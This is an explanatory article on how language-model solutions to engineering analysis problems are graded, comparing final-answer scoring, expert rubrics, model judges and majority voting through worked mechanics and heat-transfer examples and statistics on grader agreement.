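# Grading language-model solutions to engineering analysis problems with expert rubrics

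## How an engineering solution is graded

An engineering analysis problem describes a physical object and its surroundings and asks for a quantity, such as the force on a support or the temperature of a wall. Before calculating anything, the solver has to decide how to simplify the object and which equations to use. Most engineering benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) grade a language model's solution by comparing its final number with a stored answer. The alternative, which comes from teaching, is for an expert to write a rubric (a list of criteria with points attached) and for a grader to judge the whole solution against it. A solution can score well under one method and badly under the other, and two graders using the same rubric can give it different scores.

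### The stages of a solution

*An N-Plus-1 GPT Agency for Critical Solution of Mechanical Engineering Analysis Problems*, by MIT mechanical engineers Patera and Abeyaratne (2025), divides a solution into four stages: supplying missing information, choosing a mathematical model, solving the model and checking the result.

A steel bar is clamped to a wall at one end and sticks out horizontally, an arrangement engineers call a cantilever. The bar has length L = 1 m and a square cross-section, 20 mm on a side. A load P = 100 N hangs from the free end. How far does the tip sink?

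The problem statement gives no stiffness, so the solver looks up Young's modulus E, which measures how strongly a material resists stretching and is about 200 GPa for steel. Patera and Abeyaratne call this stage data completion, and it takes judgement as well as reference values. For example, the bar's own weight, about 31 N, lowers the tip by another 1.4 mm. The answer should include this only if deflection is measured from the level of the clamp rather than from the tip's position before loading, and the problem statement does not specify which.

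Most engineers would choose Euler–Bernoulli beam theory as the mathematical model. It assumes that flat slices across the bar stay flat and perpendicular to its axis as it bends. The curvature at each point then equals the bending moment divided by EI, where I is the second moment of area, which measures how well the cross-section's shape resists bending. For a rectangle of width b and height h, I = bh³/12. A full three-dimensional elasticity calculation would be more exact, and Patera and Abeyaratne point out that nobody would prefer the beam model to it if time and money did not matter. The right model is therefore one that is good enough for the time and money available, and graders can disagree about what is good enough.

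Solving the model is routine. The bending moment at a distance x from the wall is P(L − x). Integrating twice, with zero deflection and slope at the wall, gives a deflection of P(3Lx² − x³)/6EI, which is PL³/3EI at the tip. With I = 1.33 × 10⁻⁸ m⁴, the tip sinks 12.5 mm.

In the last stage, the solver confirms that the calculation carries out the model correctly (verification) and argues that the model would match a measurement (validation). For this bar, a careful solver might note that the shear deformation that beam theory ignores would add only about 0.004 mm to the deflection. The highest stress is 75 MPa, far below the roughly 250 MPa at which ordinary structural steel begins to deform permanently, so the assumption of elastic bending holds.

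Because the stages involve choices, a problem can have several correct solutions, as Patera and Abeyaratne stress. For example, a solver who measures from the level of the clamp, includes the bar's weight and says so will report 13.9 mm.

### Marking the answer and marking the work

Graders usually start with a reference solution, which is a worked solution that an expert has written or approved. They compare other solutions against it. The reference here is the calculation that ends in 12.5 mm.

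Final-answer scoring marks a solution right or wrong by its end result alone. It needs a tolerance, the largest numerical difference from the reference value that still counts as correct. *ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of engineering problems generated by computer programs, accepts an answer within 0.2% of the reference value or within one unit of the last digit that either number displays, with the allowance for the solver's own rounding capped at 1%. For the cantilever, this rule accepts 12.4 and 12.6 mm but rejects 13 mm. School examiners can be more lenient. SQA's *Physics* (2022), the marking principles of the Scottish Qualifications Authority, allows a candidate to round to one figure fewer than the least precise data, so with three-figure data 13 mm would earn the mark. Neither rule would accept 13.9 mm. A tolerance allows for rounding, but a different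 defensible assumption usually changes the answer much more than rounding does.

A rubric is a list of criteria with points attached, which a grader uses to score a solution. For the cantilever, take a rubric of 10 points:

- model: 3
- deflection formula: 3
- section property (the second moment of area): 2
- arithmetic and units: 2

Other experts would weight the work differently. Marshman, Sayer and colleagues (2021) drew up a 10-point rubric for physics problems in *The challenges of changing teaching assistants' grading practices*. It gives 2 points for describing the problem, 2.5 for naming and justifying the principles, 3 for applying them properly, 1 for the mathematics and 1.5 for a reasonable result. Students get extra credit for evidence that they checked the result. The cantilever rubric has no points for checking, so the solver who worked out the shear and the stress earns no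 points for that work.

Partial credit means points for the sound parts of a solution that is incomplete or ends in a wrong result. Some studies give the derivation a process score, separate from the score for the final answer. Others add up all the points and set a pass threshold, the number of points at which a solution counts as correct. Patera and Abeyaratne also use a pass threshold, with a 100-point grading template, a rubric that an expert writes for one problem to cover all the solutions that should count as correct. In the cantilever example, the threshold is 7 of 10 points.

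### Three solutions to the cantilever problem

One solver works correctly up to the last division, then misplaces the decimal point and reports 1.25 mm. The solution scores zero if only the final answer is graded. Under the rubric, it loses one or both of the points for arithmetic and units and scores 9 or 8 out of 10.

Teachers deduct quite different amounts for such a slip. *Interpretability Framework for LLMs in Undergraduate Calculus* (2025) applies the same rubric to students and language models, and usually gives 80–90% of the credit to a sound solution with a minor arithmetic or sign error. SQA's standard calculation carries three marks, for the relationship, the substitution and the final answer, and a solution with an arithmetic error loses one of them. There is also a case for harsher marking, because an engineer who designs around 1.25 mm will get a bar that sags ten times as far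 as planned, and a quick check would have caught the error.

Suppose instead that the solver misplaces the decimal point earlier, in the second moment of area, and then divides correctly by the wrong value. The result is again 1.25 mm. Many examiners allow for error carried forward, which means they give credit for a later step done correctly on a wrong value or equation from an earlier step. A grader who does this takes off only the 2 points for the section property and gives 8, while one who does not also withholds the arithmetic points and gives 6, which is a fail.

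Cambridge International's *Science mark scheme terms for teachers* explains that the allowance spares a learner a second penalty for the same mistake, and applies it only to marks that the examiners have labelled for it. Under SQA's rules, a candidate who correctly uses a wrong final answer from part (a) in part (b) can still earn full marks for part (b), but reusing a wrong intermediate value from part (a) counts as a new error. In SQA's example, a candidate gets the radius of a space station's orbit wrong while working out the answer to part (a), reuses that radius in part (b), and scores one mark out of three for each part.

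Another solver swaps width and height in the second moment of area and writes I = hb³/12. Because the section is square, I is unchanged and the solution still gives 12.5 mm. For a bar 20 mm wide and 40 mm high, the same formula would give 6.25 mm instead of the correct 1.56 mm. This is a right answer by flawed reasoning, meaning a correct final result reached through at least one wrong or unjustified step. The solution passes final-answer scoring. Under the rubric, a grader who compares the value of I with the reference gives 10, while a grader who reads the formula gives 8. A stricter grader may also withhold the arithmetic points because the calculation uses a wrong formula, which leaves 6.

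SQA withholds some or all of the marks for a correct answer if the working shown is wrong. A candidate who writes R = I/V for the resistance of a resistor (it should be V/I), but then divides correctly and reports the right answer of 5.0 Ω, gets one mark out of three. A candidate who finds the speed of a pendulum bob with an equation for straight-line motion gets none, even though the number is correct. But a candidate who writes only "5.0 Ω", with no working, gets all three. Cambridge International also gives no answer marks for a correct number from an entirely wrong approach, but full marks for a correct number with no working shown. Under both sets of rules, a solver who reaches the right number by a faulty method can score higher by leaving out the working.

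Graders left to their own judgement can create the same incentive. Marshman, Maries and colleagues (2016), in *From Instructional Goals to Grading Practices*, gave 43 physics teaching assistants two student solutions to a problem about a stone whirling on a string. Both reached the correct force, 1292 N. One had a diagram and explained its steps, and the explanation revealed two mistakes that cancelled out. The other had only three lines of working, all of which also appeared in the longer solution. When the assistants marked them as quiz answers, the explained solution averaged 7.1 out of 10 and the shorter one 8.3. The assistants mostly subtracted points for the faults they could see. SQA (2021) instructs its markers to add marks for what candidates demonstrate instead, but that helps only if the rubric has points for explanation. In the swapped section example, no grader could have found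 the error if the solver had written "I = 1.33 × 10⁻⁸ m⁴" without the formula.

The remaining solver avoids the cantilever formula by joining the bar to its mirror image on the far side of the wall, removing the wall and turning the whole thing upside down. This gives a beam of span 2L that rests on a support at each end and carries a load 2P in the middle. By symmetry the beam stays level at its midpoint, just as the bar did at the wall. The textbook deflection for such a beam is load times span cubed over 48EI, which here gives (2P)(2L)³/48EI = PL³/3EI, or 12.5 mm.

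This is a valid alternative route, which means a sound solution that differs from the reference solution in its method or in a defensible assumption. A grader who follows the argument gives 10, or perhaps 9 if the solver left out the sentence about the midpoint. A grader who looks for the reference solution's steps marks the model and the formula wrong and gives 4, for the section property and the arithmetic.

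| Solution | Tip deflection | Final-answer scoring | Rubric score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decimal slip | 1.25 mm | wrong | 8 or 9; 6 if the slip is in I and the grader does not carry errors forward |
| Width and height swapped | 12.5 mm | right | 10 if the grader checks the value of I; 8 if the grader reads the formula; 6 if a wrong formula also forfeits the arithmetic points |
| Symmetry | 12.5 mm | right | 9 or 10 if the grader follows the argument; 4 if the grader looks for the reference steps |

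With the threshold at 7, each of the three can pass or fail.

Language models produce both kinds of mismatch. Gull and colleagues compared solutions with intermediate values that a program had computed. They found that solutions with wrong answers still contained about half of those values, and that most wrong answers came from calculation slips. They also found that in up to 23% of a model's correct answers, the solution showed a calculation whose result did not follow from the numbers in it.

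Reading thousands of solutions by hand is slow, so many studies use a model judge, a language model that applies a rubric to another model's solution. Whoever sets up the judge has to decide in advance how it should handle the issues on which human graders differ. In *BenGER*, a benchmark of German law examinations, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) give their judge the task, the reference solution and the solution to be marked. They instruct it to award comparable points for defensible alternatives and to avoid punishing the same error twice. A solution passes at 50 points out of 100. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) describes a judge with two settings, a strict one that keeps close to the rubric and a liberal one for instructors who want to reward conceptual understanding and partial progress. The cantilever solutions could score differently under the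 two settings.

Even with instructions, the judge may miss the fault. Gull and colleagues planted 60 misstated rules, much like the swapped formula for I, in solutions with correct answers. Each of the four model judges they tried labelled at most about a third of these rules as errors.

### How closely graders agree

Grader agreement is how closely two or more graders score the same solutions. The obvious measure for pass/fail marks is the share of solutions on which they give the same verdict, but this can overstate agreement because some verdicts match by chance. Suppose two graders mark the same 100 solutions and each passes 90. If they both pass 85 and both fail 5, they agree on 90%. But if they had assigned passes and fails at random, at the same rates, they would still have agreed on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% on average.

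Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. It is κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For these two graders, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44. If each had passed 50 of the 100 solutions and they had still agreed on 90, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa would have been 0.80. If one grader passed every solution without reading it and the other passed 90, they would agree on 90% of the solutions, but kappa would be 0.

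Statisticians call high agreement with low kappa a paradox, which *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) credits to Cicchetti and Feinstein (1990). That paper omits kappa because one verdict dominates its validation data, and instead reports raw agreement and two other corrected measures, PABAK and Gwet's AC1. These two measures stay high in such cases; for the two graders above, they are 0.80 and 0.88. Gull and colleagues met the same problem when they asked experts to approve the programs behind their benchmark. The experts approved nearly all of them, and agreement was 0.914 on Gwet's measure but 0.589 on a version of kappa for several graders.

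The low figure reflects real disagreement between the two graders, not just a quirk of the formula. Both graders failed only 5 of the 15 solutions that at least one of them failed. That should worry anyone who wants the graders to catch bad solutions, and the 90% figure doesn't show it.

For scores on a scale, researchers often report a correlation. Pearson's coefficient r is 1 when one grader's scores rise in exact proportion to the other's, even if there is a gap between them. A grader who always gives two points less than a colleague therefore has a perfect correlation with that colleague, but their mean absolute error, the average size of the difference between their scores, is 2. With a pass threshold of 7, the stricter grader fails every solution that the colleague marks at 7 or 8, including the decimal slip. The mean absolute error doesn't show the direction of the differences, so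 a grader who is two points too high half the time and two points too low the other half also has an error of 2. Nagl and colleagues report all of these measures, and their judge had a correlation of 0.76 with human graders and a kappa of 0.60.

### Consistent grading and correct grading

None of these figures shows that a grader is right. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) objects to the usual practice of choosing model judges by kappa or correlation, because these measure how well a judge matches another source of marks. When the correct marks are known, it recommends measuring accuracy against them by averaging the share of good solutions that the judge passes and the share of bad ones that it fails. If one of the two graders above had been right about all 100 solutions, the other would have passed 85 of the 90 good ones and failed 5 of the 10 bad ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.72. The grader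 who passes everything scores 0.5.

A judge can also be consistent and still be wrong. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) had model judges choose the better of two answers, repeated the comparisons and reversed the order of the answers. Two of the judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, reproduced their own verdicts with a reliability of at least 0.95 but had a marked bias towards one position in the pair. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of wins for the first position was 12.5 percentage points away from an even split. A judge that scores one solution at a time cannot have this bias, but it can make other mistakes just as consistently. If it always checks the value of I and never the formula, it will give the swapped section 10 points on every run.

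Human graders show the same gap. In their 2021 study, Marshman and colleagues had 15 teaching assistants mark the two solutions to the whirling-stone problem, first without the 10-point rubric and then with it. For the explained solution with the cancelling mistakes, the rubric cut the standard deviation of the scores from 1.24 to 0.70. The average hardly moved, from 7.93 to 7.98, while the experts' score with the same rubric was 6.5. For the bare solution, the average fell from 7.07 to 6.07, closer to the experts' 4 but still two points too high, mostly because the assistants gave credit for principles that the student had never stated. To set the experts' scores, four of the researchers marked each solution separately, came within a point of one another, and discussed the differences until they agreed on a score.

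## Expert grading templates for mechanics and heat transfer at MIT

Patera and Abeyaratne needed expert marks to test a system they had built. The system gives a language model the same problem in several separate runs, then has another copy of the model compare all the solutions and recommend one. The default model was OpenAI's o4-mini at high reasoning effort, and the problems came from two MIT undergraduate subjects, one in mechanics and one in heat transfer. The solving runs do their arithmetic by writing and running short Python programs, to prevent slips like a misplaced decimal point. Most of the mistakes in the paper's examples are in the physics or geometry rather than the arithmetic.

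The expert who writes a problem's 100-point grading template also uses it to give each solution a grade G. The system being graded is never shown the template. For simplicity, the pass threshold for G is the same for every problem. Two sets of ground rules shape the template. Under the first, solvers should give a value and summarize all four stages of the solution, especially verification and validation. The second limits them to readily available data, small systems of equations, and at most a few partial differential equations in time and one space dimension, so even an accurate three-dimensional simulation breaks the rules.

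The paper reproduces none of the templates and gives no value for the threshold. It mentions no second grader, so it has no kappa or other measure of grader agreement. The authors call the two sets of problems small and report the average success rate over them only as "close to 1". They list an automatic grader that would apply the template as future work. The paper does describe a handful of problems in enough detail to show what a template has to handle.

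### The ruler, the cane and the apple

In one problem, someone stands a ruler on end on a rough surface and presses down on the top with a palm. The solver must find the force P at which the ruler starts to bow sideways, in terms of its length L, its cross-section a by b, and its Young's modulus E.

Engineers call this buckling. The load depends on the second moment of area I for bending in the ruler's thinner direction, which is the smaller of ab³/12 and a³b/12. The model got this right in both runs. The load also depends on how the surface and the palm hold the two ends, which the problem statement leaves unclear. A pinned end can rotate but not shift, a fixed end can do neither, and a free end can do both. The formulas below come from the University of Washington's *Compression and Buckling*, and the last column applies them to a steel ruler 300 mm long, 25 mm wide and 1 mm thick.

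| Ends of the ruler | Buckling load | Steel ruler |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed, one free | π²EI/4L² | 11 N |
| Both pinned | π²EI/L² | 46 N |
| One pinned, one fixed | 2.046π²EI/L² | 93 N |
| Both fixed | 4π²EI/L² | 183 N |

The largest load is sixteen times the smallest, so the template has to list the acceptable assumptions, each with its own formula. Patera and Abeyaratne would give full credit for any of the correct solutions, and they think a solver who points out the ambiguity deserves extra credit.

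One of the two runs treated the ruler as pinned at both ends, and the other as pinned at one end and free at the other. The comparing model preferred the second, while the authors say that there is no single correct answer. But the second assumption is doubtful as they describe it, because a column hinged at its foot, with nothing holding its top, falls over under any load. AMESweb's *Column Buckling Formulas & Effective Length Factors (K)* lists that combination as unstable. The University of Washington notes support the same conclusion. They begin with a rigid column, pinned at the base and held upright by a sideways spring, whose critical load is the spring's stiffness times the column's length. Without the spring, that load is zero. Perhaps the run used the fixed–free formula and was labeled imprecisely, in which case its answer is a quarter of the other one and quite defensible. An expert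 who adds a solution to a template because a model proposed it still has to check that it is physically possible.

The cane problem is also about buckling, but it asks for "a conservative estimate" of the heaviest person whom a cane can safely support. Patera and Abeyaratne would therefore deduct points from any solution that does not use the end conditions with the lowest buckling load. If the problem did not ask for a conservative estimate, a solver could defend several assumptions about the ends, and a pinned–pinned calculation that could lose points here could earn full marks. The word "conservative" indicates which way to err, but not how a hand and a floor actually hold a cane. The expert also has to decide how far caution should go, because the lowest load of all belongs to the pinned–free cane, which cannot support anyone.

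In the apple problem, a photograph shows an apple next to a ruler. The apple has come out of a refrigerator at 280.15 K (7 °C) into a kitchen at 296.35 K, and the solver must predict its average temperature over time. The two runs solved the heat equation by different approximate methods, which a template should allow. They also differed in their physics, since only one included thermal radiation from the kitchen walls.

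Every simple analysis leaves something out, as beam theory leaves out shear, so the expert has to judge how much an omission matters. At these temperatures, a surface like an apple's gains about 5 watts per square metre by radiation for each degree of difference from the walls. Standard formulas for natural convection, the slow air movement caused by the temperature difference, give about the same figure for an object of that size. Ignoring radiation therefore nearly doubles the predicted warming time. Patera and Abeyaratne had measurements from a student project, and report that a good simple analysis gets within 35% of the measured time constant. The run that included radiation came much closer to the measurements than the run that omitted it. The template should deduct points for this omission, even though the run was otherwise very good and its method was easier to follow.

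### The pinned assembly

For one mechanics problem, the paper reproduces the comparing model's full report on ten solutions. The structure has three members of negligible weight. A vertical post ABCD has a pinned support at A and a roller at D. A horizontal bar BEG of length L is pinned to the post at B. Below the bar, an L-shaped bracket with one horizontal and one vertical arm is pinned to the post at C, a distance b below B, and to the bar at E, a distance a from B. An anticlockwise couple M, which exerts no net force, acts on the bar at its far end, G. The task is to find the horizontal component of the force that the pin at B applies to the bar.

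The usual method takes the members apart. Let the pin at B push on the bar with components Bₓ and Bᵧ, and let the bracket push on it at E with components Eₓ and Eᵧ, counting rightward and upward as positive. The bar does not turn, so the moments about B add up to zero:

aEᵧ + M = 0, which gives Eᵧ = −M/a.

Forces act on the bracket only at its two pins. The online textbook Engineering Statics calls such a part a two-force member. The two forces can balance only if they are equal, opposite and directed along the line between the pins, whatever the shape of the part. The line from C to E rises by b over a horizontal distance a, so

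Eₓ = (a/b)Eᵧ = −M/b.

The bar does not move sideways either, so Bₓ + Eₓ = 0 and

Bₓ = M/b.

The problem is multiple choice, and M/b is option (d). Some of the wrong options are answers to other questions. For example, M/a is the vertical component of the same force, and M divided by the height of the post is the horizontal force at each support.

Eight of the ten runs chose (d). Runs 4 and 8 chose "none of the above". According to the comparing model, they had used the bar's whole length L as the lever arm instead of a. That makes Eᵧ equal to −M/L, and if the remaining steps are correct, the answer becomes Ma/(bL), which is not among the options. A grader who gives credit for later steps that follow correctly from an error could give these runs most of the points. But for another multiple-choice problem, Patera and Abeyaratne require both the right option and sound supporting work, and runs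 4 and 8 would fail under that rule.

Run 9 chose the right option, but the comparing model criticised its reasoning. If success means choosing (d), the success rate is 0.8, the reported figure. If it means reaching the threshold on a template, run 9 could pass or fail. For example, if the expert takes off 25 points for weak reasoning, run 9 scores 75, which passes at a threshold of 70 but fails at 80, where the success rate drops to 0.7. Ten runs are too few to measure the model's long-run success rate that precisely, since eight successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 0.5 to 0.94. But the difference between 0.7 and 0.8 here isn't due to chance, because both figures describe the same ten solutions.

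It is debatable whether run 9 deserved to lose points. In the comparing model's output, the logic of this very short solution is described as incomplete because it merged the pins at B and C into one horizontal force balance and "glossed over" the fact that the bracket is not a simple horizontal link. Patera and Abeyaratne go further in their summary and call the reasoning faulty.

A short, valid alternative solution fits much of this description. Engineering Statics allows an engineer to draw a free-body diagram (a sketch of one object and all the outside forces on it) for any combination of connected parts. When the diagram includes both the bar and the bracket, the forces at E are internal and cancel. Only the pins at B and C and the couple M act from outside, and horizontal balance makes the horizontal forces at B and C equal and opposite. The vertical force at B acts along the line through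 C, so it has no lever arm about C, while the horizontal force has a lever arm of b. A single moment equation about C, M − bBₓ = 0, therefore gives Bₓ = M/b. This solution does not use the direction of the force in the bracket.

If that is what run 9 did, the criticism is unfair, and the solution should lose at most a few points for explaining too little. If run 9 treated the bracket as a horizontal link, the criticism is right, because a horizontal force at E would pass through B and could not resist the couple there. Engineering Statics warns students that a wrong free-body diagram can still produce a correct result, but insists that the diagram is still wrong because other engineers rely on it to see what the calculation is modelling. The paper prints the comparing model's description of run 9 but not the run itself, so it is unclear which approach run 9 took. An expert with the solution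 could probably settle this in a minute if the template covered the shorter method.

The comparing model also missed a mistake in a heat-transfer problem about how the heat loss from a thin vertical plate in still air grows with its length L. In natural convection, the heat transfer coefficient scales as L^(−1/4) and the area as L, so the heat loss scales as L^(3/4). All ten runs at high reasoning effort found this, as did nine of the ten at low effort. The remaining run used the formula for air driven by a fan, which gives an exponent of 1/2, and then chose the option with an exponent of −1/2. The comparing model noted the wrong formula but not the wrong choice of option. It had no grading template and was not asked to award points, so these cases are only weak evidence of how an automatic grader might perform.

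### Voting instead of grading

The system runs the model repeatedly because single runs are unreliable. In the paper's opening example, a horizontal beam is hinged at one end, and a rope passes over a frictionless pulley. One end of the rope holds a ball of weight W that rests on the beam, and the other end pulls up on the beam. The task is to find the force the ball exerts on the beam.

The rope carries part of the ball's weight W, so the ball presses with a force N = W − T, where T is the tension. Suppose the rope hangs vertically on both sides and is attached at a distance s from the hinge, with the ball at a distance d from the hinge. Moments about the hinge give Ts = Nd, so N = Ws/(s + d). If the rope is attached halfway between the hinge and the ball, the ball presses with a third of its weight.

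o4-mini at high effort solved this flawlessly in one run and got it badly wrong in the next. Over a larger number of runs, which Patera and Abeyaratne do not specify, it succeeded about 85% of the time. That is a 2025 figure for a 2025 model. OpenAI released GPT-5 when the paper was almost finished, and the authors report that its average success rate on their problems was higher, without giving a number. They still recommend at least three runs. On a problem from the first week of the mechanics course, about stretching a bar of varying cross-section, one of three GPT-5 runs made a sign error. The comparing model sided with the other two and found the error.

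If runs succeed independently with probability 0.85, a majority of three is right about 94% of the time. This is an example of Condorcet's jury theorem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), if voters are independent and each is right with the same probability above one half, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows, approaching certainty.

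Patera and Abeyaratne turn this into a formula for the confidence that a particular vote deserves. Suppose that a problem has one correct solution and one incorrect one, and that each run is correct with probability p. Of N runs, M agree on the majority solution. Either those M runs are right and the other N − M wrong, which has a probability proportional to pᴹ(1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᴹ, or it is the other way round, with a probability proportional to (1 − p)ᴹpᴺ⁻ᴹ. The chance that the majority is right is the first quantity divided by the sum of the two, which simplifies to

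1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)²ᴹ⁻ᴺ).

If p = 0.8 and six of eight runs agree, the exponent is 4, (0.2/0.8)⁴ is 1/256, and the majority is right with probability 0.996. If three of four runs agree, the probability is 0.941. The main advantage of this method is that nobody has to write or apply a template.

The exponent 2M − N is the majority's lead, so at p = 0.8, votes of 4–0, 6–2 and 52–48 all give 0.996. This is absurd for the 52–48 vote, because a model that is right 80% of the time would almost never split that way. Such a vote suggests that p is close to one half, but the formula keeps p fixed regardless of the vote.

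The paper suggests that one way to estimate p is from the vote itself, as M/N. For the 6–2 vote this gives 0.75 and a confidence of 0.988. But M is by definition at least half of N, so the estimate is never below one half, and the formula never gives the majority answer less than even odds. If the model is right only 20% of the time on this problem, a 6–2 majority is right with probability 0.004, and the eight votes look the same in both cases. The paper acknowledges that the estimate can mislead when p is not above one half, and proposes backing it up with the average success rate over a whole set of problems. That average comes from an expert grading solutions with templates, so voting can spare the expert from grading every new solution only after the expert has graded enough old ones.

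An accurate average can still conceal problems on which the model usually fails. Suppose that p is 0.9 on 95 problems out of 100 and 0.1 on the other five. The average is 0.86, and with that value the formula gives a 6–2 majority a confidence of 0.999. The true figure is 0.95, because a 6–2 vote is equally likely on both kinds of problem and the majority is nearly always wrong on those five. Running the model a thousand times per problem would not help, since those five would produce large wrong majorities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a general version of this result. Voters who never influence each other can still share misleading evidence, and the reliability of even an enormous majority is then limited by how often the shared evidence supports the right answer.

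For copies of one model, the shared evidence includes the training data. Patera and Abeyaratne cite the textbook claim that radiation matters only at high temperatures, which is false for the apple. If the model has learned this claim, every run may leave out radiation. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) point out that users can't tell a unanimously wrong panel from a unanimously right one, and that shared errors make unanimously wrong panels more common than the formula for independent errors predicts.

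Majority answers are sometimes wrong in practice. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed sets of 50 runs on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. When at least 80% of the runs of OpenAI's gpt-4.1 agreed, as they did on the pinned assembly, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. That error rate cannot be assumed for the MIT problems, because o4-mini solved most of them, whereas gpt-4.1's majority answers were right on only about half of the GPQA cases overall. It does show that agreement is weak evidence of correctness when the average success rate is poor. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models on the same questions and found that voting was less accurate than a single run on 56.6% of the problems for one model and 65.7% for the other. When a model's most common answer is wrong, a single run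 will sometimes give the right one, but a large vote almost never will.

Newer models that reason at length before answering are wrong less often, but their errors are more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched the reasoning mode of two Qwen3 models on and off and took eight answers per problem on five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the larger model on a set of competition mathematics problems, the chance of a match rose from 0.30 to 0.49, and the share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right fell from 37% to 14%. An engineer who relies on voting would see fewer wrong majorities with such a model, but the remaining ones would probably look more convincing.

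Voting can also select a wrong answer when several answers are defensible. Suppose 30% of the runs on the ruler problem assume pinned ends, 30% assume one fixed and one free end, and 40% make the same mistake in the second moment of area. Then 60% of the runs are correct, but the most common answer is wrong. The formula does not apply here because it assumes a single correct solution. Patera and Abeyaratne recognise this and say that the system should then recommend a set of solutions. Their prototype prompts the comparing model for only one recommendation, which they find too rigid in such cases.

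Their other safeguard is to let the comparing model overrule the vote. In the apple problem, one run included radiation and one left it out, so the vote was tied, and the comparing model recommended the run that included it. The researchers expect that it would often side with a lone correct run against several that had all left out the same physics, because an omission is easier to recognise than to avoid. They mention anecdotal evidence of the model picking out one correct solution from a varied set of wrong ones. If every run makes the same omission, comparing them won't reveal it, and the only remedy they see is to change the solving model's instructions.

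Overruling a majority vote can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) therefore counts the wrong answers a method corrects separately from the right answers it makes wrong, and finds that methods differ in both. Patera and Abeyaratne publish no such count. In their apple example, overruling the vote seems to have corrected a wrong answer. In their ruler example it may have done the opposite, since the comparing model rejected the pinned–pinned solution in favor of one that, as their paper describes it, has a buckling load of zero.

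## What exam marking shows about graders, rubrics and reference solutions

For each MIT problem, one expert wrote the grading template and applied it. Each grade therefore depended on that expert's judgement, the points in the template and the solutions the expert had thought of, and we can't tell how much each contributed. Studies of exam marking offer better evidence, because researchers have given the same answers to different graders, rewritten a rubric, and removed the reference solution before marking again. Some studies used students' answers and some used answers from language models.

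### Changing the grader

*Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?* (Borges, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on 5,579 questions from 50 courses at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. GPT-4 got about 66% right. Both models are long out of date, but the way the researchers checked the grading is still instructive.

Two models answered the 2,119 questions that called for a written answer, using eight prompting methods each. This produced 33,904 answers, far too many to mark by hand, so GPT-4 marked them. Given the question, the official solution and the answer, it chose one of four grades: correct (1), almost correct (0.66), mostly incorrect (0.33) or wrong (0). To check the results, 28 teaching staff from 11 courses graded 3,732 of the answers, covering 933 questions, on the same scale, without knowing which model or prompt had produced each one. This took them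 about five minutes per answer, or more than 300 hours in total.

GPT-4's average grade was only 2.75 percentage points higher than the staff's, but the two gave the same grade to 34–45% of the answers, depending on the model and the prompt. Two graders choosing at random from four grades would agree on 25%.

Two graders can give nearly the same average while disagreeing on individual answers. If a teacher gives one answer 1 and another 0, and GPT-4 gives them 0.66 and 0.33, the averages are almost identical but neither grade matches. GPT-4 used these two middle grades far more often than the staff did. Differences between courses also cancelled out. In Software Engineering, the staff gave one set of GPT-4's answers 62% and GPT-4 gave them 86%. In Mathematics of Data, the staff gave another set 94.5% and GPT-4 gave them 69%. With a pass threshold of 70%, GPT-4 would pass the Software Engineering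 answers and fail the Mathematics of Data answers, and the staff would do the reverse.

Which prompt scored higher depended on who graded the answers. The staff gave GPT-4's answers an average of 63.5% when a simple prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and 68.3% when a longer prompt also asked the model to reassess its first attempt. When GPT-4 did the grading, the average fell from 70.9% with the simple prompt to 67.7% with the longer one. The margins of error are 7 to 9 points, so neither ranking is secure.

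These results don't show who was right. Two models and two prompts give four answers to each of the 933 questions, or 3,732 in total. That matches the number of human grades, so each answer apparently had only one, and the data can't show how often two teachers would have disagreed.

The grader seems to matter far less in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026). Lin took 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations in eight subjects, including physics, mathematics and Chinese. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 each answered them at three levels of reasoning effort, producing six answer sheets. Lin added a blank sheet and a sheet of official answers. The same two models, again at three levels of effort, then served as six judges and graded each of the eight sheets three times, for a total of 3,456 grades.

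Lin measured the judges' influence by splitting the variance of the scores, a measure of how widely they spread around their average. Suppose judge A scores three answers 9, 6 and 3, and judge B scores them 8, 5 and 2. These scores vary because some answers are better than others and because A is more generous than B.

The answers' average scores are 8.5, 5.5 and 2.5, which differ from the overall average of 5.5 by 3, 0 and −3. The squares of these differences add up to 18. Multiplying by the number of judges and dividing by one less than the number of answers gives a mean square of 18 × 2/2 = 18. The judges' averages are 6 and 5, which give a mean square of 0.5 × 3/1 = 1.5 in the same way. A third mean square measures the variation that these two effects leave unexplained, which statisticians call the interaction between answer and judge. Here it is zero, because A is exactly one point more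 generous on every answer. If B had given 7, 5 and 3 instead, it would not be zero, because B would have been two points harsher than A on the best answer and no harsher on the worst.

The variance due to the answers is their mean square minus the unexplained mean square, all divided by the number of judges: (18 − 0)/2 = 9. The variance due to the judges is their mean square minus the unexplained mean square, all divided by the number of answers: (1.5 − 0)/3 = 0.5. The answers thus account for 95% of the total variance and the judges for 5%.

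For the six sheets that models wrote, Lin's split was 95.6% for the answer, 0.2% for the judge and 4.3% for the interaction. The judges gave almost the same grades on average, and their remaining disagreement was about particular answers. Increasing a judge's reasoning effort changed its average grade by at most 0.006 of full marks, whereas increasing GPT-5.6 Luna's effort in answering raised its score from 0.790 to 0.934. Two stronger and more expensive models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, gave nearly the same grades as the cheaper judges.

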